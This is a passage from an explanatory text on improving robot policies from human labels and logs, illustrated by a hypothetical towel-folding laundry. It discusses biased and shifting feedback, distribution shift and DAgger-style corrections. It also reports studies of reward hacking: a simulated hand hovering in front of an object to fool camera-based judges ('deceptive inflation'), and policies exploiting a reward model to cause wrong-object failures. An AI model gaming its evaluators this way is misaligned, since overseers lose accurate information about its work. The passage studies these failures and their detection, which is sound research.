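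Expectations can also push judgements the other way. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. The trainers learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, then watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Trainers scored each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

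The first step of that round was identical for everyone. On average, trainers praised it when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. The average score was 9.8 from trainers whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Individual scores varied a lot, and the last two averages did not clearly differ, but the difference between them and the first is convincing.

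This is close to the definition of an advantage, which measures an action against what the policy normally achieves. Suppose that after a bad grasp, carrying on leads to a good fold 20% of the time, putting the towel down and starting again 60%, and reopening the gripper 80%. If the robot nearly always carries on, starting again has an advantage of about +0.4. Once the robot has learned to reopen the gripper, that advantage falls to −0.2. An employee who praises starting again before this change and criticises it afterwards has applied the same standard both times, although the labels contradict each other.

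COACH, a method by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses human feedback directly as the advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. This matters because people stop praising what a learner already does well. If a method treats feedback as a fixed reward, the missing praise may count as a lower reward and cause the learner to unlearn the behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

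COACH works as intended only if people judge actions relative to the current policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three plausible ways a trainer might give feedback and found that COACH could behave sub-optimally under all three. They proved that a modified version converges in each case. This guarantee covers only the learning rule, so a trainer who praises bad moves in Tetris will still teach the agent to play badly.

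Research cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people who expected little of a robot judged it more favourably. Stored labels make this bias harder to deal with, because the laundry might train version 60 on labels that employees gave version 41, when an acceptable fold still impressed them. Hiding the version number helps less than it seems, because anyone who watches 200 clips a day soon learns what to expect of the robot.

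A practical safeguard against shifting standards is to mix the same 20 old clips, unannounced, into each month's work. If employees passed 17 of them in March and pass only 13 in June, their standard has risen, though the clips can't show which month's standard was right. Another safeguard is to ask employees to compare two folds, since an employee who is equally generous to both will still pick the better one. But that choice can't show that both folds were unacceptable.

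### What the camera hides

A careful, consistent and impartial judge can still be wrong about what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the project behind the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. People therefore preferred those clips, and training made the behaviour more common.

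The team solved this particular problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. The fix worked because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned such cases into a theory. In their model, the judge sees an observation *o*, such as a video, forms a belief about what really happened, and scores the attempt by its expected worth under that belief. If *G*(*s*) is the true worth of a course of events *s*, and *B*(*s*|*o*) is the probability that the judge gives to *s* after seeing *o*, the apparent worth is:

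*G*_obs(*o*) = the sum over all possible *s* of *B*(*s*|*o*) × *G*(*s*)

In the laundry, 60 of the 850 folds marked successful are rumpled underneath. If a smooth fold is worth 1 and a rumpled one 0, an employee who knows from experience that about 7% of neat-looking folds are rumpled will value each neat-looking fold at 0.93. A reward model trained on the employee's answers learns to give all of them 0.93, so training does not discourage hidden rumples. The reward model will still give each neat-looking fold 0.93 even if the share that are rumpled rises to half.

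Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the judge, a policy that is best by apparent worth but not by true worth must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", people overestimate the policy's results more than they would those of the truly best policy, as with the hand in front of the object. In "overjustification", the policy gives up some true worth to make good work look good, as a robot would if it spent ten seconds holding each towel up to the camera. Training that rewards appearances can produce either fault without any intention to deceive.

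A learner that knew exactly what the judge believed could sometimes correct for this, but Lang and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons. An apparent worth of 0.93 fits both an employee who values smooth folds at 1 and rumpled ones at 0, and an employee who doesn't care about rumples and values both at 0.93. If the employee only ever sees the top of the towel, no number of answers can distinguish these two cases.

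*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the idea further. If the learner knows that a person believed the robot hand was holding the ball, it can attribute the praise to holding the ball and not to hovering in front of it. The ambiguity disappears when the observations people judge are varied enough to separate all the features they care about. The laundry could provide that variety by also filming some towels from below. The work is theoretical, and its weakness is that the learner needs to know what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest that large pre-trained models might approximate these beliefs well enough, but they haven't tested this.

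For now, better camera views are the more dependable remedy. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an automatic judge of robot videos, warns that nobody can certify success or failure if the object is out of sight or the video ends too soon. It also lists folding among the tasks that remain hard to judge. Forcing a verdict in such cases does damage because each false success enters the training data as a good example, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out. That simulation study also tried to detect false successes from the robot's joint sensors, but the signal depended on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensors would not pick up.

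An employee at the laundry could turn over a random 100 of the 850 towels labelled "successful" that day. About seven would be rumpled, which would show that the true success rate is nearer 79% than 85%. The other 53 or so rumpled towels would keep their wrong labels. The laundry would need a second camera to correct those, and even a second camera would reveal only the faults visible from its position.

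### When people want different things

If people still disagree when they can see the robot's behaviour well, have clear criteria and are asked the same question repeatedly, they probably want different things. Voting is then the wrong way to combine their judgements, because it treats the minority's preferences as errors.

Suppose 60% of the laundry's customers prefer careful folds and 40% prefer faster ones. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons gives careful folds a score 0.41 higher, and a policy that maximises the score will fold carefully every time, so the minority never gets the faster folds it prefers. Collecting more labels from the same customers would not change this. The comparisons also record which fold each customer prefers, but not how strongly.

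At the other extreme, giving every customer their own policy would require each customer to supply enough labels to train it, and somebody would have to test hundreds of policies. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that medical powered exoskeletons need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States, which makes a separate policy for every wearer hard to scale.

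PREC looks for a small number of groups of people with similar preferences. It first trains a network on everybody's recordings, without labels, to predict what happens next. On top of this shared network, it trains a few reward models, one for each group. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains their "good" and "bad" labels, retrains each reward model mainly on its own members' labels, and repeats the two steps. Labels from outside a group count for 5%, so that the reward model for a group of two or three people doesn't memorize their mistakes. Finally, PREC trains one policy for each group.

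Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 simulated users and four simulated walking or running bodies. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as steady posture, regular steps and low energy use, and labelled 50 or 100 short clips. The researchers measured how well each user's assigned policy matched that user's weights. Policies for three or five groups matched better than a single pooled policy or one policy per person, both on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. This largely held after the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

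The best choice depended on the number of labels. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot, PREC clearly beat both alternatives with 10 to 50 labels per user. With 500 labels per user, individual policies gave the highest average satisfaction. The pooled policy served the least satisfied users surprisingly well when labels were scarce, but did much worse for them as the number per user rose from 100 to 500. The additional data exposed it to more of the conflicts between users.

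These users were programs with exact and stable preferences, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Real preferences may not fall into three distinct groups. Somebody has to choose the number of groups, and a person who fits none of them still gets a policy made for others. PREC also can't distinguish a shared preference from a shared mistake. If ten employees all overlook rumples, the method may put them in one group and train a policy that matches their mistaken judgements.

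The laundry should therefore settle questions of fact first, by turning towels over, and group people only by their preferences. It should ask customers for these preferences, since those of employees hardly matter. With 50 labels from each of 30 customers, two or three folding styles seem realistic, and the laundry could let customers switch if their assigned style is wrong.

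## Distribution shift: where the records stop being a guide

Even a log with perfect labels covers only the towels and lighting that past robots encountered and the movements they made. Training makes mistakes rare on average across the logged situations, but customers depend on how well the new policy folds in the situations it reaches. These two sets of situations can come to differ in at least five ways, each of which leaves a different trace in the log.

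### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar towels

Suppose a policy trained by copying makes one mistake per 1,000 decisions in situations like those in the demonstrations. A fold of 200 decisions then has an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake. One mistake can lead to others, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. A fold would then average about 19 wrong decisions, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later decisions.

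Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general limit. Let *T* be the number of decisions and ε the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured in situations the demonstrator reaches. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then:

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + *T*²ε

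For the laundry, the extra loss is at most 200² × 0.001 = 40. The number of decisions, *T*, is squared because a mistake can happen at any decision and can spoil all the decisions that follow. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the task's length, so the limit isn't just cautious.

The limit is much lower if ε describes situations that the policy itself reaches. To measure and reduce that error, a person has to show what to do in those situations, which is the idea behind a data-collection method called DAgger. The result becomes:

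cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + *uT*ε

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Setting *u* = 1 assumes that an expert could correct almost any mistake at once, and it limits the extra cost to 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If recovering from a mistake added as much to the total as ten bad decisions, the limit would be 2. If a mistake tore the towel, *u* could approach 200 and the limit would return to 40. The figure of 0.2 also leaves out a small constant in DAgger's guarantee and assumes that the policy's error rate is still 0.001 in the messier situations the policy itself reaches.

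*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when a robot simply copies a demonstrator, its shortfall in reward can grow more slowly than the square of *T*, the number of steps. The result assumes that training maximizes the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, that one network makes the decisions at every step, and that this network can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall then grows only in proportion to *T*, and if the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, it need not grow with *T* at all. But people rarely fold the same towel the same way twice. With such variable demonstrators, growth with the square of *T* can return when rewards arrive at every step, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

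Robots also choose from a continuous range of movements, which can make copying harder. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof that errors can grow exponentially in this setting. If an error grew by 5% per decision, 200 decisions would multiply it by about 17,000.

One remedy is for the robot to carry out a chunk of several movements before looking again, because constantly reacting to a slightly wrong position can amplify the error. This is guaranteed to limit the error only if small disturbances fade by themselves, as when a position controller pulls a gripper back onto its path. A crooked towel doesn't straighten itself, so folding laundry may require the other remedy, which is to add small random movements while a person demonstrates. The person has to correct them,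 so the log gains examples of recovery. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues support both remedies with proofs and simulations, but their evidence doesn't include tests on cloth.

When errors compound, a policy predicts people's actions well on stored demonstrations but performs worse the further it gets into a fold. Engineers can also compare each new image with the most similar one in the training data. If the difference grows between decisions 20 and 150 in failed folds but stays flat in successful ones, small mistakes are probably leading the robot into situations the training data doesn't cover.

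### High estimates for actions nobody tried

Training that favours actions with high predicted rewards can end up favouring the value function's mistakes. Suppose that after a bad grasp, the robot can reopen the gripper, put the towel down and start again, or flick the towel open from the middle. The log contains many examples of reopening and starting again but no flicks. In this invented case, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low:

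| Action | Real chance of success | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen the gripper | 0.80 | 0.78 or 0.82 |
| Start again | 0.60 | 0.55 or 0.65 |
| Flick the towel | 0.45 | 0.00 or 0.90 |

All three estimates are right on average, but half the time the flick's estimate is 0.90 and the policy chooses it. Otherwise the policy reopens the gripper. On average it predicts an 85% chance of success and achieves 62.5%, whereas always reopening the gripper would achieve 80%. Choosing the highest estimate favors overestimated actions, and the largest errors occur for the actions with the least data.

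The highest estimate tends to be too high even when no action is better than another. Suppose three actions all succeed 60% of the time and each estimate is off by 0.1 in a random direction. The highest estimate is 0.5 if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, and 0.7 otherwise, so it averages 0.675.

The error then spreads to earlier decisions. Training adjusts the prediction at decision 20 to match the prediction at decision 21, so an overrated flick also raises the score of the bad grasp before it. No data contradicts the estimate until a robot tries the flick.

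Lin (2026), in *Online Policy Improvement via Reliable Critics and Deployment-Aligned Data*, traces overestimated values in simulated control tasks to a mismatch between the policy that collects the data and the policy that the value function evaluates. A soft constraint that kept the two policies closer together improved performance. Wang and colleagues avoid estimating the value of untried actions when they train their value function. For each situation, they choose a point within the range of values that logged actions receive, and they choose a lower point when the range is wide, because a wide range suggests uncertainty. They also train two value networks and use the lower prediction.

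On eight real-robot tasks, adjusting for uncertainty in this way raised the average score after training on stored data to 0.88, from 0.84 with a fixed point in the range. Scores fell slightly for making juice and packing shoes.

The clearest sign of overestimation is a gap between predicted and actual success. If the value function predicts success for 90% of the folds that include a flick and employees pass only 45% of them, the network extrapolated beyond the logs to reach its estimate. Before running the new policy on a robot, engineers can list the decisions where it strongly prefers an action that the old policy almost never took, and check how many logged attempts support that preference.

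### Changes in towels, lighting, grippers and people

A policy can also become outdated without retraining when conditions change. A new lamp changes the images but not the way cloth moves, while thicker towels change both. Worn gripper pads are harder to notice because the images look the same but the towel slips more often, so grasps that succeeded in the log may now fail.

People's behaviour changes too. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticizes tests that replay a fixed record of human behaviour, because people and robots adapt to each other. If employees notice that the robots grasp flat towels best, they may start to lay the towels out flat. A policy trained on last month's heaps then has an easier task than the one in the log, until a new employee goes back to heaps. A new hotel customer may also want its towels folded in thirds, which immediately changes which folds count as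 "successful".

Wang and colleagues argue that robots should learn during deployment partly because objects, places and preferences change. Their experiments don't separate how much these changes hurt performance from how much more practice improves it, so it remains unclear how quickly a robot's records go out of date in ordinary work.

The laundry can detect drift by leaving one policy version unchanged on a few robots. If version 41 succeeds 85% of the time in March and 75% in May, retraining can't have caused the drop. The old clips that employees relabel each month help rule out stricter labeling. A single robot makes 250 attempts in five days, and chance typically shifts its success rate by about 2.3 percentage points, so a ten-point drop would stand out within a week. A drop on one robot suggests wear, while a drop on every robot at four in the afternoon suggests sunlight. If the drop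 begins on the day of a delivery, the towels may be the cause.

### A reward model that meets new behaviour

A reward model also goes out of date, because it summarizes judgements of past behaviour. Suppose the laundry trained its reward model on folds by version 41, in which a straight outline nearly always meant a good fold. Version 55 learns to push a loose strip under the towel, which leaves a lump but makes the outline straight, so the fold scores high. An employee would reject the fold at a glance, but the overnight training run uses only the reward model's scores.

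*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a general-purpose reward model for robots, trained on more than a million recorded attempts. The researchers included failures because a reward model in use often has to score attempts unlike those it learned from. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a policy trains against Robometer.

The researchers trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the results table. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Sometimes it pulled the upper drawer instead, which they counted as a wrong-object failure.

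| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate but also nearly tripled wrong-object failures. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have approved the new policy. The gap between the two kinds of training was 14 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. In simulation, where the team ran many more trials, the gap was about nine points, and a second reward model had a similar effect.

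Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the test included only wrong-object failures, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the reward *r* while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point:

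new share of an outcome = old share × (average of exp(*r*/β) for that outcome) / (average of exp(*r*/β) for all attempts)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both became more common, replacing attempts that achieved little.

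The same rule suggests that laundry folding is at risk when a trick scores above the policy's average. If good folds score 0.9 and failures 0.2, the average at 85% success is about 0.80. The trick of tucking in a strip would then spread if it scored 0.85, but not if it scored 0.70. A policy that already works well is therefore less exposed to mediocre tricks, though one that looks like a good fold could still spread.

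Engineers can apply this test before training. They run the current policy a few hundred times, have people sort the results by type of failure, and compare each type's average score with the average for the attempts it could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main simulation studies, and the team made seven of them before training. In a cube-stacking task, the test flagged one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, attempts stopped stacking the wrong cube after training.

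The team also repaired the reward by returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulator and scoring the new images. Policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of real trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. The laundry couldn't use this repair, because its mistakes involve the towel itself. It would have to label some tucked-in folds and retrain the reward model. The drawer experiment doesn't exactly match the laundry's case, because Robometer wasn't trained on this robot's older logs. But if nobody updated an in-house reward model, training could likewise favor behavior that the model wrongly scores highly.

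*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a case of total exploitation. A policy was trained on a vision-language model's scores for assembling a nut, and its predicted reward rose throughout training, but it never completed the task. A few human verdicts easily catch a failure like this. The drawer case needs a separate count for each type of failure, because a better policy doesn't prove that its reward is faithful, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) cautions. In the laundry's log, the warning would be a reward score that rises faster than the pass rate on randomly chosen clips, or one type of failure that grows while total failures fall.

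### A policy that shapes its own records

Improving the robots also changes the log. The laundry's robots make 120 bad first grasps a day, or 840 a week. If a better version makes only six a day, a week of data contains 42. Operators also take over less often, and the few interventions that remain come from unusual cases. If each new version trains only on the latest week, its data consists almost entirely of smooth folds, and little in the training preserves its ability to rescue a bad one. It may have lost that ability by the time slippery towels arrive and bad grasps return.

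Training a robot on new tasks can make it worse at old ones, and researchers call the extreme form of this catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured it on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They trained a large pretrained policy on five one-armed tasks in sequence, with 500 demonstrations each, and scored every task from 0 to 100 with credit for partial completion. After training on the fifth task, pushing a box, the policy scored 32 on the fourth, folding a towel. It scored 96 on towel folding when a fifth of the training batches came from a small store of earlier demonstrations.

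| Training | Average score, five one-armed tasks | Average score, five two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| New task plus stored examples | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| All tasks at once | 82.6 | 83.2 |

The store held only about a fifth as many demonstrations as a single task had supplied, and all the earlier tasks shared that space. A store one-tenth that size still prevented most forgetting. How often training used the store mattered more than its size. When 5% of batches came from the store, performance on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average. At 50%, performance on earlier tasks improved, but the policy learned new tasks less well.

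More reassuringly, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained policies forget much less than small ones trained from scratch, and that knowledge can survive inside the network even when performance drops. Zhu, Hong and colleagues object that such studies used simulated tasks that resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) also reports severe forgetting in a large pretrained policy, whose success rate on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after it learned new tasks from expert demonstrations. Rehearsing the policy's own attempts reduced the forgetting.

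The training method may explain part of the disagreement. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that a pretrained policy forgot little when it learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning from its own attempts, and a lot when it copied demonstrations. Copying can require large changes to the network when the demonstrator took an action the policy would almost never have chosen, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among actions the policy already takes.

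All these experiments switched abruptly from one task to another. The laundry's log would narrow gradually while the task stayed the same, so the robot would probably lose skills more slowly, but nobody would be testing those skills in the meantime.

Data selection can narrow the range of situations a log covers. *Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained real robots to insert a chip into a slot, using a value function to mark the best 30% of the data as high quality. Insertion and overall success both improved. But the strict filter also removed examples of routine grasping, and the robots failed early in the task more often than with a policy that copied all the data.

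To spot this kind of narrowing, the laundry should count how many bad grasps, interventions and towels of each type every training set contains. A falling count is a warning even if the success rate is rising. Once a month, employees could also set up 50 bad grasps by hand. If the current version recovers from 25 and an older one recovered from 40, the robots have become worse at recovering in a way the daily figures don't show.

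### What the remedies cost

The most dependable remedy is to collect fresh attempts with the current policy, because they show which situations it reaches and what happens in them. However, the robots will make real mistakes during these attempts. Suppose the laundry tries the flick after 20 bad grasps. About 11 of the folds would fail, compared with four if the robots had reopened their grippers. The laundry can accept seven extra failed folds to learn that the flick doesn't work, but the same experiment with glassware or near a patient might be unacceptable.

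New data can also make a policy worse. In the chip task, Xia, Ren and colleagues started with a policy that succeeded 46% of the time and collected 500 new attempts with human help. Treating every human correction as a good example cut success to 20%. The operators typically needed two or three tries to insert the chip, so the policy probably learned their failed tries too. When a strict filter based on a value function selected the useful parts instead, success rose to 56%, and it reached 86% after two more rounds. The harm depends on the task, though. In taking blocks apart, which requires less precision, copying all the corrections gave 66% success, close to the 70% with the same filter.

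Keeping the new policy close to logged behaviour limits the harm a wrong estimate can do. A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. With β = 0.1, raising the probability of reopening the gripper from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the reward by about 0.03. Raising the probability of the flick from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers it by about 0.28, so that change needs a much larger predicted benefit to be worthwhile.

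The penalty applies equally to good and bad new movements, and it can't correct a faulty reward. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only delayed them. For learning from new attempts, Xia, Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, freezing the original policy and training a small network to add limited corrections. This protects old skills but prevents the robot from learning movements that need larger corrections.

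Pessimistic methods lower the predictions instead. If the laundry subtracts each action's possible error from its estimate, the flick drops from 0.90 to 0.45 and reopening the gripper scores higher. But if the flick actually succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would never find out, because it wouldn't try it. Wang and colleagues warn that value functions trained on stored data can become too conservative to guide later learning on working robots. To reduce the mismatch between the two stages, their system uses the same training objective in both.

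Mixing old data into training protects rare skills and takes modestly more computation. Zhu, Hong and colleagues needed 5,000 training steps per task instead of 4,000 to make room for the stored examples. Old data also takes up storage, raises privacy concerns and may teach the robot something that is no longer true. A robot that learns from attempts made with fresh gripper pads, for example, may move at a speed at which worn pads drop the towel. The laundry could draw a fifth of each training batch from a store of bad grasps, rescues and less common towels, if the log records the towel type and the age of the pads. Engineers could then remove the attempts that no longer apply and keep the rest.

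## Retraining by imitating selected actions

Once the laundry has chosen its training data, the simplest way to change the policy is to keep the successful attempts and train the policy to repeat the actions in them. Researchers call this filtered imitation. The only judgement it requires is an outcome label for each attempt, and the training works the same way as copying demonstrations.

### Copying the successful attempts

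Filtering works because good actions are more common in successful attempts than in the full log. If the new policy matches the filtered data exactly, then in any given situation:

new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate after that action / average success rate in that situation)

After the laundry's 120 bad first grasps, the robots reopened the gripper 42% of the time. Reopening led to a good fold in 80% of cases and carrying on in 20%, so 45% of all these attempts ended in a good fold. Filtering for good folds therefore raises the probability of reopening to 0.42 × 0.80 / 0.45, or about 74%. A second round, with fresh attempts by the new policy, would raise it to 92%, and a third to 98%.

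An action that has zero probability before retraining still has zero probability afterwards, however good it might be. Filtering also keeps every action in a successful attempt. Of the 850 good folds, 54 began with a bad grasp, and training copies those grasps. Bad grasps fall from 12% of all first grasps to 6%, when they should fall to zero.

The filter removes failed attempts, so training gets no direct information about where robots tend to go wrong. Retraining also changes the policy less as robots improve. At 99% success, the filter removes one attempt in a hundred, and the policy mostly copies itself. Amin and colleagues warn that a policy trained simply to copy its own past behaviour will keep making the same mistakes.

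Published results are mixed. In *VLAW* (2026), two rounds of filtered imitation improved a policy for real robots. But in *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025), a policy repeatedly retrained to imitate its own successes in simulation soon levelled off at a low success rate.

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a large pretrained policy one demonstration of each of ten long simulated tasks, after which it succeeded in 33.5% of trials. Practice with filtered imitation raised that to only 39.0%, and more than half of the gain came from a single task. A method that used a value function reached 91.2%. At one critical moment in a task, the filtered policy's actions stayed close to the starting policy's and failed, while the value-based method found a successful action that was far from them.

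In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got much better results from filtering on real robots. They discarded failed attempts and trained the robot to imitate the successful ones, including those in which a person had stepped in. After 1.5 hours of training, a robot inserted a thin moisturizer container into its base in 80% of trials. The method also outperformed two that relied on value functions, which Lu and colleagues consider unreliable when a robot chooses long chunks of movement.

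Without human help, the same robot's success rate was 0%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the difference helps explain the disagreement with Kowshik and colleagues, whose robots practised alone. Filtering can be enough when the policy already succeeds fairly often and sometimes tries the better action, but otherwise someone has to supply that action.

### Corrections in the robot's own situations

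In the version of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that Ross and colleagues describe, a policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then controls the robot, and a human expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation the robot reaches. Engineers add these situations and actions to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

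Expert corrections help because skilled people rarely make the robot's mistakes. Someone who folds towels well won't demonstrate how to recover from gripping a towel four centimetres inside the corner. When the policy makes that mistake, the expert's correction shows what to do next.

In early rounds, DAgger can let the expert's action control the robot part of the time, so that an untrained policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. But Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that sharing control this way is hard on people. When the robot ignores their actions, they feel as if they're turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to the car. If control keeps switching between person and policy, the controls seem to lag, and people may start to overcorrect.

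Their human-gated version, HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to take control:

1. A policy learns from ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy controls the robot while a person watches.
3. If the person thinks the robot is getting into trouble, they take over and keep full control until the situation is safe.
4. Engineers add only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data.
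5. A new policy learns from the demonstrations and all the corrections so far, and then controls the robot in the next round.

In the laundry, an operator might spend five seconds reopening the gripper and taking hold of the corner, then hand control back. That adds ten decisions to the training data, all from a situation the policy handles badly. A new demonstration of the whole fold would add 200, mostly from situations the policy already handles well.

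Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. All the policies started with 10,000 recorded human actions, and each method added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final tests, a real car drove among simulated obstacles. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy stayed on the road and had no collisions. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the tests covered only five arrangements of obstacles.

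HG-DAgger also estimates when the policy is likely to need help. It trains several networks and records how much they disagree each time a person takes over. The average disagreement at the later takeovers becomes the warning threshold. Simulated drives that began above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that began below it. A laundry could use a similar threshold to call an operator, but the method still depends on someone who can recognise danger and react quickly.

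### What corrections leave unfixed

Corrections work best on large, obvious mistakes. Amin and colleagues say that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that corrections don't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. A laundry operator has a clear reason to step in when a gripper misses a corner, but not when a fold takes 110 seconds instead of 100. Zhu and colleagues point out that late corrections teach the robot how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid making it.

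In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded in an average of 36.3% of trials across five tasks. Corrections collected with HG-DAgger on several robots raised that to 81.0%. Six people who operated the robots remotely averaged 80.7% on the same tasks. The close match suggests that the operators' skill may limit what their corrections can teach. But it is partly a coincidence, since the policies did better than the operators at arranging flowers and worse at charging a phone.

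Adding robots didn't reliably help. In a stool-assembly task, the policy succeeded 80% of the time after retraining on corrections from four or eight robots, but 63% of the time with corrections from 16. People may have been unable to watch 16 robots properly, though the data also changed in other ways. Retraining on corrections from just one robot lowered success from 63% to 2%, perhaps because the policy learned the quirks of that robot and its operator.

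### Using failures to search for successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* introduced Collective Experience Learning in October 2026. The method begins after these corrections end. People then label each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watch for safety, but they no longer show the robots what to do. Successful attempts go into a shared store, and the policy learns to copy actions from them. The software uses failed attempts to search for successful ones that passed through a similar situation, but the policy never copies the failed attempts.

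Suppose one of the laundry's robots reaches for the towel's edge to make the second grasp. Its right gripper closes on air at second 62, and an employee ends the attempt at second 64. The software uses the recording from second 60.7 to second 63.7 as its search query. It leaves out the last 0.3 seconds because those frames may show only what happened after the failure.

A frozen copy of the policy's vision network converts each camera image into a four-by-four grid of features. The software combines these with the robot's joint positions, so two moments count as similar if the scenes look alike and the arms are in similar positions. In every stored success, the software finds the stretch that differs least from the query on average. The matching frames must be in the same order, but the successful stretch can last up to twice as long as the query, to allow for slower movement.

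The software keeps the ten closest stretches and adds a second to both ends of each. One might come from robot 12, which took hold of the edge between seconds 55 and 59 of a good fold. Seconds 54 to 60 of that fold then become more likely to appear in training. The log divides into overlapping chunks of movement, each a second long, and every chunk has a weight that determines how often training uses it:

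new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the chunk that lies inside a matched stretch

A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. Its weight rises to 1.44 if the whole chunk lies inside a matched stretch and falls to 0.44 if none of it does, so training draws the matched chunk 3.3 times as often as the unmatched one. A chunk that keeps matching failures approaches a weight of 8.3, while the effect of a single match gradually fades. In the paper's T-shirt task, a robot failed to grasp the shirt's right corner, and the search found the same step in successful attempts with shirts of other colours.

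The paper uses a simplified model to explain why this focus should help. Suppose 10% of towel folds fail at the first grasp and 2% of those that continue fail at each of the three later stages, for an overall success rate of about 85%. In the model, the benefit of copying a successful example grows with the square of the failure rate at that stage. This is because when a stage rarely fails, copying a success barely changes the policy, and any improvement adds little to the overall success rate. An example of a good first grasp therefore helps 25 times as much as an example from a later stage.

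The argument depends on the assumptions that the stages fail independently and that the search favours those that fail most. The crooked fold violates both. Its bad grasp happened at about second 10, but the attempt continued to second 100, so the search would use seconds 96.7 to 99.7. It would find good endings to other folds but no good first grasps. To prevent this, employees at the laundry would need to end bad attempts promptly or mark where they went wrong.

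### Results with up to 96 robots

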